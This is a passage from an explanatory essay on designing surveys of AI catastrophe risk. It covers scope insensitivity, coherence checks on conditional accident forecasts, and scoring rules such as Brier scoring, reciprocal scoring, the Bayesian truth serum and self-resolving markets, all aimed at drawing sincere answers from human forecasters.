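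Random error can also inflate small probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an end-of-scale effect, in which errors near 0% or 100% tend to push answers toward the middle. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% can give an answer that is at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but it can be several points too high. If errors add half a point to both of a forecaster's answers, 0.1% and 0.2% become 0.6% and 0.7%, and a relative risk of 2 shrinks to about 1.2.

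Until someone tests the formats on experienced forecasters, a designer can at least use the same format for P(U) and P(U|c), accept as many decimals as people want, and repeat each answer in another format, such as "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000", which would catch misplaced zeros. If the questionnaire lists known risks for comparison, they should range from 1 in 2 to 1 in many millions, in even steps on a log scale, and forecasters should be able to enter a probability lower than the last item. The designer could also have half the panel answer in percentages and the other half in "1 in X", then check whether the relative risks agree even if the levels don't.

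### Scope insensitivity

A form that can record a doubling is no use if the forecaster gives the same answer whatever the size of the event. Psychologists use the term scope insensitivity for answers that hardly change when the size, severity or time span in the question changes greatly. They noticed it in economists' surveys of what people would pay to protect nature. In the best-known example, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and base their answer on how that image makes them feel. A forecaster who pictures one frightening AI accident might react the same way whatever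 the death toll.

Probability forecasts show the same problem with time. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a test from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. Some forecasters estimated the probability that Syria's Assad regime would fall within three months, and others within six. Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk had been constant, 40% over three months would have meant 64% over six. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that a constant risk would imply for six months, although none of them had seen both versions.

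Forecasts over three or six months cover much shorter spans than forecasts for 2030 or 2100. *Long range subjective probability* tests longer spans with questions posed in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders or status as nuclear powers would change. The answers could not all be checked until 2022. Such changes have known rates, so questions about them would also be good practice for an AI panel.

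For AI, the best evidence on time spans comes from the tournament. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
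| | Specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These forecasters clearly responded to both severity and time. If they had assumed a constant yearly risk, their answers would have risen about 3.5-fold between the 2030 and 2050 deadlines. Instead, the specialists' extinction figure rose 55-fold and the superforecasters' rose 300-fold, presumably because they expected AI to be far more capable by then. But the question listed all three dates together, which makes it obvious that the answers should differ. The 300-fold increase is also unreliable, because a forecaster who writes 0.0001% may mean one in a million or just "practically zero", and it would be rash to assume the former given the results of the public survey.

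A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 and by 2200, supposing that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The median answers were 1% and 3% among 78 superforecasters, and 6% and 7% among 23 specialists. The specialists' median rose by only one percentage point even though the second question added a century, but someone who thinks humanity will either lose control of such systems within a few decades or learn to manage them should give nearly the same answer to both questions.

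### Death tolls and deadlines as tests

A designer can test for scope insensitivity by asking about the same AI accident with a death toll of at least 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million. Here are sensible answers from another invented forecaster, who also puts the probability of extinction at 2%.

| Deaths in an AI accident before 2031 | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Accident and extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 0.32% |
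| At least 100,000 | 1% | 15% | 0.15% |
| At least 10 million | 0.2% | 30% | 0.06% |

P(c) can't rise from one row to the next, because every accident that kills 10 million people also kills 1,000. The joint probability in the last column can't rise either, for the same reason. This second rule catches errors that are easy to miss. Suppose he had given 4% and 5% in the first row and 3% and 10% in the second. The worse accident would be less likely and would imply a higher probability of catastrophe, as one would expect, but the joint probability would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, which is impossible.

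No such rule applies to P(U|c). An answer of 8% in all three rows would be coherent, although most people would expect the figure to rise with the death toll, and a designer may reasonably be suspicious if it doesn't. A forecaster could give that answer after careful thought because he sees the alarming fact as an AI system killing people against its developers' wishes, and thinks the number of victims depends mainly on whether the system was running a factory or a power grid. Or he might think that a much bigger accident is stronger evidence of danger but also brings much stricter regulation. If the extra evidence doubles his estimate and the regulation halves it, his answer is still 8%.

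Deadlines need separate treatment because an accident "by 2050" includes every accident by 2030. If the forecaster gives the 1,000-death accident a 4% chance by 2030, he must give it at least 4% by 2050. Suppose he gives it 12%. P(U|c) would usually be lower for the later deadline, since earlier accidents are more worrying. But the joint probability of U and c was 0.32% for 2030 and can't be lower for 2050, so P(U|c) for 2050 must be at least 0.32% / 12%, or 2.7%.

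The answers for P(c) help interpret a flat P(U|c). Giving the same P(c) to at least 1,000 deaths and at least 10 million breaks no rule of probability, but it implies that no AI accident could kill 5,000 people without killing millions, which hardly anyone believes. A forecaster whose P(c) falls steeply as the death toll rises, while P(U|c) stays at 8%, has evidently read the death tolls and probably means the 8%. If both are flat, the forecaster probably wasn't paying attention to the numbers. A designer can check by asking for one sentence on why the death toll makes no difference.

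### One form or several

If each forecaster sees all three death tolls, the researcher can check every person's answers against the logical rules and needs a smaller panel. But anyone who sees the three versions side by side knows that the survey is about size, and can give rising answers without thinking about any of the accidents. This design therefore hides the insensitivity to size that would affect an ordinary questionnaire, in which the accident appears once with a single threshold.

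Giving each forecaster only one version, as in the Assad test, reveals that insensitivity. But it doesn't show whether any individual's answers are coherent, or whether everyone on the panel responds a little or a few people respond strongly. It also needs three groups, each as large as a split-ballot test requires. With AI panels, if a handful of worried specialists happened to be in the 10-million group, the panel could appear sensitive to death tolls when it isn't.

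A designer can get both comparisons from one survey by randomly choosing which death toll each person judges first, then showing the other two. The first answers allow a comparison between people who have seen only one version, and the full set shows how each person's answers vary with the death toll. People should be able to revise their first answer, but the researcher should keep the original. If the first answers average about 8% for every death toll and the later ones range from 8% to 30%, forecasters can take size into account but don't do so unprompted. In that case, a single question about "at least 1,000 deaths" would have measured their reaction to AI accidents in general.

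## Getting sincere answers when the outcome may never be scored

A forecaster can understand the accident question, answer coherently and adjust sensibly for the death toll, yet still give a probability she doesn't believe. Researchers normally discourage this by paying for accuracy, so that an insincere answer costs her money. When the outcome is human extinction by 2100, an insincere answer costs her almost nothing and can even earn her more than a sincere one.

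### What a false answer costs

Under a proper scoring rule, stating one's true probability gives the best expected reward. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On a $100 stake, the forecaster receives

payment = $100 × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²]

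Suppose the accident has already happened, and she believes that the probability of extinction is 8%. If someone could pay her even after an extinction, she would face these payments:

| Stated probability | Payment if extinction | Payment if no extinction | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $15.36 | $99.36 | $92.64 |
| 4% | $7.84 | $99.84 | $92.48 |
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $92.00 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 8% but writes 4% loses 16 cents on average compared with writing 8%. This expected loss is always the stake times the squared difference between the stated and believed probabilities, here $100 × 0.04², so she minimizes it by stating the probability she believes.

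But her conditional forecast is scored only if the accident happens. If P(c) is 10%, the expected cost of writing 4% falls to 1.6 cents. Sceptics have even less to lose, because the rule squares the difference between the probability they believe and the one they write, and both are small. Someone who believes 0.2% and writes 0.1% halves the relative risk at an expected cost of a thousandth of a cent.

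The rule stays proper even when the chance of payment is small. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that multiplying every reward by the same probability leaves the best answer unchanged. A larger stake could therefore compensate for a rare event, but it would have to be $62,500 for the same understatement to cost $10. The forecaster would also have to wait until 2100 to be paid, and at 3% annual interest, 1.6 cents paid then is worth about 0.2 cents today.

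Extinction is a worse problem than delay because nobody could collect a payment afterwards. She can therefore ignore what she would be owed if humanity went extinct, and if humanity survives, the lowest answer pays most. Before the accident, she would earn 4.4 cents more in expectation by writing 4% than by writing 8%, and 5.9 cents more by writing 0%. Lehmann gives the example of a company that asks for the risk of its own bankruptcy and pays after the quarter ends, so anyone who cares only about the payment should answer zero.

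### Motives other than money

With so little money at stake, other motives can determine a forecaster's answer. A forecaster who wants to look open-minded may report a larger change than she expects, because "nothing would change my mind" sounds dogmatic. A specialist who has publicly put the risk at 20% may keep every conditional answer close to that figure out of loyalty to it. Someone who expects officials to act on the survey may overstate the risk after an accident so that one would trigger new rules, or understate it to prevent them. That temptation would grow if governments followed the advice of Sarma and colleagues and chose in advance which events would make them reassess their plans.

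Payment schemes are poorly suited to the last of these motives. Lehmann notes that these schemes assume the respondent doesn't care how her answer is used, and that advisers with political aims need different mechanisms. A few cents, or even a few hundred dollars, will hardly sway a forecaster who hopes to get a law passed or blocked.

*Conditional Trees* could have encouraged interviewees to exaggerate. McCaslin and colleagues offered them $1,000 if their interview produced one of the project's "highest value" questions, without explaining the prize further. An interviewee could reasonably have guessed that claiming a big change in her own estimate would help her idea win, though there is no direct evidence that anyone exaggerated. The prize is more likely to have affected the interview figures than the published relative risks, which come from later surveys that paid a fixed sum. The fixed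 sum removed the reason to exaggerate but gave people no financial reason to be careful.

Evidence about these motives is mostly indirect. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann reviews, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. This shows that people make themselves look good when it costs nothing, but the participants were not forecasters and the question was about generosity. In the AI surveys, most superforecasters reported that most 2030 events would barely change their estimates, which is some evidence against a strong wish to look open-minded. But they could also have given those answers out of loyalty to an earlier figure.

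Pride in accuracy may also partly replace money as an incentive. For an experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) gave 17 superforecasters a survey that took other participants about 40 minutes. The superforecasters spent a median of two and a quarter hours on it, for $25 and a chance at a prize. But they would learn within four weeks how well they had done, while people forecasting extinction by 2100 get no such feedback.

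### Scoring one panel against another

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. The researcher recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most. The researcher can pay them within days. As Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

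Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. All ten would resolve by the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better.

| Group | How to win a prize | Median error | Median time |
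|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | Be closest to the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | Be closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and both groups did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person thought likely, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). Lehmann also reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on unlikely events, scoring people against other people's combined forecast. This method improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did.

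The 2021 experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that its method would work for questions about AI risk. As Lehmann observes, its participants were predicting the answers of a panel they had reason to think were better forecasters, not one another's answers. The researchers paid that panel for matching real outcomes. An AI extinction survey has no such panel. Superforecasters are the obvious candidates, but their record is on short-term questions, and many specialists think they are wrong about AI.

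### Paying for agreement

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement, whether or not the shared answer is right. Suppose the forecaster believes 8% but expects the other group's median to be 3%. On a $100 quadratic stake, she would expect to lose 25 cents more by writing 8% than by writing 3%. This gives her a much stronger incentive to hide her opinion than the ordinary rule gave her to state it. The loss is about sixteen times what she would lose by writing 4% under the ordinary rule, and the payment is certain and soon.

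In their theoretical model, Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters care about telling the truth as well as about the prize. Each forecaster then states a weighted average of her own best estimate and what she expects the others to say. In the model these two numbers are the same, because everyone's information is unbiased and nobody has reason to think the others are wrong. AI forecasters, however, do think others are wrong. If the forecaster gave the truth and the prize equal weight, she would answer 5.5%, halfway between her own estimate of 8% and the 3% she expects from the others. If the researcher tripled the prize to encourage more effort, she would answer about 4.3%.

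Conditional questions also give forecasters an easy number to agree on, the unconditional probability. If everyone knows that the typical P(U) is 2%, a forecaster who hasn't thought about the accident can guess that the other group will say something close to 2%, and members of that group can make the same guess. Karger and colleagues describe a similar problem with three people forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century. All three could answer zero, or 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any shared answer would win the prize. Their solution is to include at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. This works only if diligent people reach the same answer, but the two camps in the adversarial collaboration were still at 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of argument.

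Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, there is only a 0.5% chance that the whole team misses it. But if each person's chance is only 1%, the team misses it 61% of the time. Someone who knows about an unpublished result at an AI company would have to assume that the other team doesn't. "Administrative disempowerment" ranked highly because one superforecaster reacted strongly to it, while seven colleagues who had read the same question did not. Under reciprocal scoring, that superforecaster would have had a reason to withhold that answer.

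The researchers have also used the method on questions that no outcome can settle. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the teams largely agreed. This shows that a panel can do the task, but the prize also rewarded agreement. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nonetheless recommends such methods for extinction forecasts, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and for judging how informative questions are and how good explanations are.

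### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec designed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to avoid rewarding the majority view. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

For the accident question, the researcher might ask whether an accident would at least double the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose 30% of the panel say yes, but the typical prediction was that 15% would. Everyone who said yes earns log₂(30/15) = 1 point, and everyone who said no earns log₂(70/85) = −0.28 points, so a minority opinion can score higher. In theory, people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so they expect it to be more common than people who disagree with them do. If so, they should also expect the group as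 a whole to underestimate how common it is, and the honest answer has the best expected score.

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and differs only in what they have since learned, which is hard to accept when the forecasters include both sceptics and worried specialists. The original version also needs a large group and requires people to choose among fixed categories. In a panel of eight, one person changing their answer shifts the frequency of that answer by 12.5 percentage points. Other researchers have designed versions for two or three people, but these are even more complicated. As with reciprocal scoring, people can earn at least as much by coordinating on a false answer as by answering sincerely.

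Most experiments haven't tested the formula itself. According to Lehmann, researchers usually tell participants that honest answers will earn them the most and leave out the mathematics. That claim worked quite well in Weaver and Prelec's donation study, where it lowered the stated donation from 77% to 47%, close to the 44% that people really gave. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation in a hypothetical ballot, compared with 40% when the vote was real. The claim lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, but it made only women and inexperienced participants more honest. Lehmann infers that it may not work well on panels of experienced men, and superforecasters are among the most experienced survey participants.

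They might also check the claim, which is true only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Lehmann calls the practice the "intimidation method" and warns that people may stop trusting researchers who overuse it. He describes one experiment in which participants saw their scores without being told that honesty would raise them, and gradually stopped claiming to recognise invented names. But he considers the evidence for such mechanisms too weak to recommend them yet.

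Paying people for agreement has sometimes made their answers worse. Gao and colleagues (2014) had people play a simple repeated game in which each player received a signal and reported it. Players whose pay depended on matching others soon learned to coordinate on false reports, while a group with fixed pay was more honest. The game made coordination easy and honest answers effortless, so it exaggerates the danger for a one-off forecast that takes an hour of thought, but it does show that fixed pay is sometimes better.

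### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that can pay participants even if the outcome is never known. People make predictions one after another, and after each prediction the market closes with some fixed probability. The market treats the final prediction as the truth and pays all but a few participants according to how close their predictions were to it. The idea is that the last person has seen all the earlier predictions and should therefore know more.

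If the final prediction is r, someone who predicted p receives a score of

r × log(p) + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p equals r. The random ending matters because nobody can be sure of being the last to speak, and anyone might set the standard for the others. If the forecaster trusts later participants to use her information well, her best guess at where they will end up is her own belief, so she should state it.

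The argument for self-resolving markets is theoretical and assumes rational participants. In a market on extinction risk, later participants would know more only about one another's opinions, since they would have no news from 2100. The result also depends on forecasters trusting whoever predicts last. If a forecaster thinks the final prediction is equally likely to come from a sceptic at 1% or a worried specialist at 20%, she earns most on average by predicting 10.5%, whatever she believes herself. A self-resolving market therefore reduces the incentive to copy the first opinion, but it still pays forecasters for guessing what the final prediction will be.

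### Forecasting the panel's later estimate

Researchers who study warning signs want to know how people would change their minds if the event happened. They can observe that change, so they could pay for forecasts of it. In 2026, each forecaster would predict what the panel's median probability of extinction will be 30 days after an inquiry confirms an AI accident, and what it will be in January 2031 if there has been no accident by then. The researchers would survey the panel again on whichever date applies and pay for accuracy with the quadratic rule. Everyone would receive a payment by early 2031, and no payment would depend on extinction.

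This scheme also replaces supposing that the event happens with predicting what forecasters will think once they learn that it has. But the prediction is about the panel's median, so a forecaster who would move to 8% herself and expects the others to move to 5% should write 5%. The researcher would have to ask for her own estimate separately, without a reward. Panel members could also steer the later median towards their earlier predictions. A second panel from the same pool, paid a flat fee, could supply the later estimate instead. Paying each person for predicting her own later estimate would be a mistake, because she could collect the reward by repeating her prediction.

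The scheme also needs people who can predict how others will react to evidence. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) tested this online with 603 people, using factual statements such as that rhino horn consists of keratin. One group gave the probability that a statement was true before and after receiving a hint with a known accuracy of 65% or 90%. A second group was told one first-group member's starting probability, the hint and its accuracy, and predicted the new probability for a chance to win $10. Their predictions were generally close. A third group predicted the average change without seeing the hint. Based on a model fitted to the data, their errors were 7 percentage points or less unless the starting probabilities were extreme, and reached 12 points when one person started at 1% and the other at 99%.

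Those are good results for probabilities near 50%, but AI catastrophe forecasts are often extreme, and a 7-point error is more than three times the forecaster's 2%. Participants also overestimated how readily others would abandon their starting beliefs. As a rough illustration, Agranov and Detkova's estimates imply that someone who started at 2% and received evidence as strong as the accident would go to about 19%, while others would predict about 36%. Bayes' rule gives 8%. Participants never had to predict the beliefs of someone who started that low, and superforecasters should do better, so these numbers only illustrate the direction and possible size of the error.

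More encouragingly, people also tended to assume that others would react as they did. A forecaster's prediction of the panel's reaction may therefore reveal something about her own reaction, even though the payment rule doesn't require it.

### Anonymity

Keeping names out of the results is free and makes it easier for forecasters to depart from their public positions. A specialist known for estimating 20% can say 5% without having to explain it to colleagues. Anonymity may also reduce the wish to look consistent, which affected answers in Falk and Zimmermann's letter-counting task when other people were judging them.

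In a small panel, however, colleagues may be able to tell who gave an unusual answer from a published chart of eight. Anonymity also doesn't remove the wish to influence policy, and might make exaggeration safer. It can also weaken the reputational incentive to work hard. Karger and colleagues recommend hiding who is on which team to prevent cheating, but they also want forecasters who value their standing among teammates and contribute visibly to discussions. A compromise is to use pseudonyms, so that teammates can judge a person's reasoning without knowing who wrote it, and to publish the forecasts without names. Researchers could test whether anonymity affects answers by telling a random half of the panel that the report will name them, then comparing the two groups' answers before publishing any.

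### Conditional pairs and cancelled bets

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues also opened their questions to the public in a series on the forecasting site Metaculus. The series asks for the probability that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. For each of four of the study's most informative warning signs, it includes a pair of conditional questions, one supposing that the event happens and one supposing that it doesn't. Once people know whether the event happened, Metaculus cancels the question whose condition proved false and leaves the other open. The series runs until July 2100.

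A real-money market on such a pair would give people little reason to trade even if the condition came true. Suppose the price puts the risk of extinction after an accident at 4%. Someone who thinks this is too high can pay 96 cents for a claim worth $1 in 2100, but a savings account at 3% would turn that 96 cents into more than $8. Someone who thinks 4% is too low would win only if humanity went extinct, and then nobody would be left to pay them. Before the accident, both would also have to accept a 90% chance that the organisers cancel the trade and return the money.

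Metaculus and Manifold mostly avoid this problem because people there compete for points, play money and reputation. But few people have forecast on these questions, and apparently only two traders set Manifold's prices for near-extinction after an AI disaster. Anyone who wanted to trigger or block a policy could easily have moved those prices.

### Forecasts that change the event

Scoring is even harder if a conditional forecast affects whether its condition comes true. The following example is adapted from Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. An official will adopt whichever of two policies is forecast to be more likely to succeed. The forecaster knows that policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has a 25% chance.

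| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Policy adopted | Expected payment on a $100 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | $75.00 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | $81.25 |

The forecaster earns more by lying about policy A so that the official chooses B, because B's result is easier to predict and nobody tests her forecast for A. The official ends up with the worse policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this in general, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of policy.

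AI accident forecasts could have a similar effect. If a respected panel announced that a large accident would raise the risk of extinction to 44%, AI companies might take enough care to prevent one. That would be good, but nobody would then find out whether the 44% was sincere or exaggerated to prompt that care.

Boeken and colleagues offer ways around their result, but these don't suit a single catastrophe. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, which again means waiting until 2100. Another is to compare forecasts with observed frequencies, but this needs at least two observations under each condition, and extinction can happen only once. They also discuss dividing each score by the probability that its condition comes about, as Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011. For an accident with a 10% chance, this would turn the $100 stake into $1,000. But the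 researcher has to know that probability, and the published forecast may be changing it.

Under the scheme that pays forecasters for predicting the panel's later estimate, a researcher could seal the forecasts until the event happens or its deadline passes, so that they cannot influence that estimate. But then nobody could use the forecasts to decide which warning signs to watch in the meantime.
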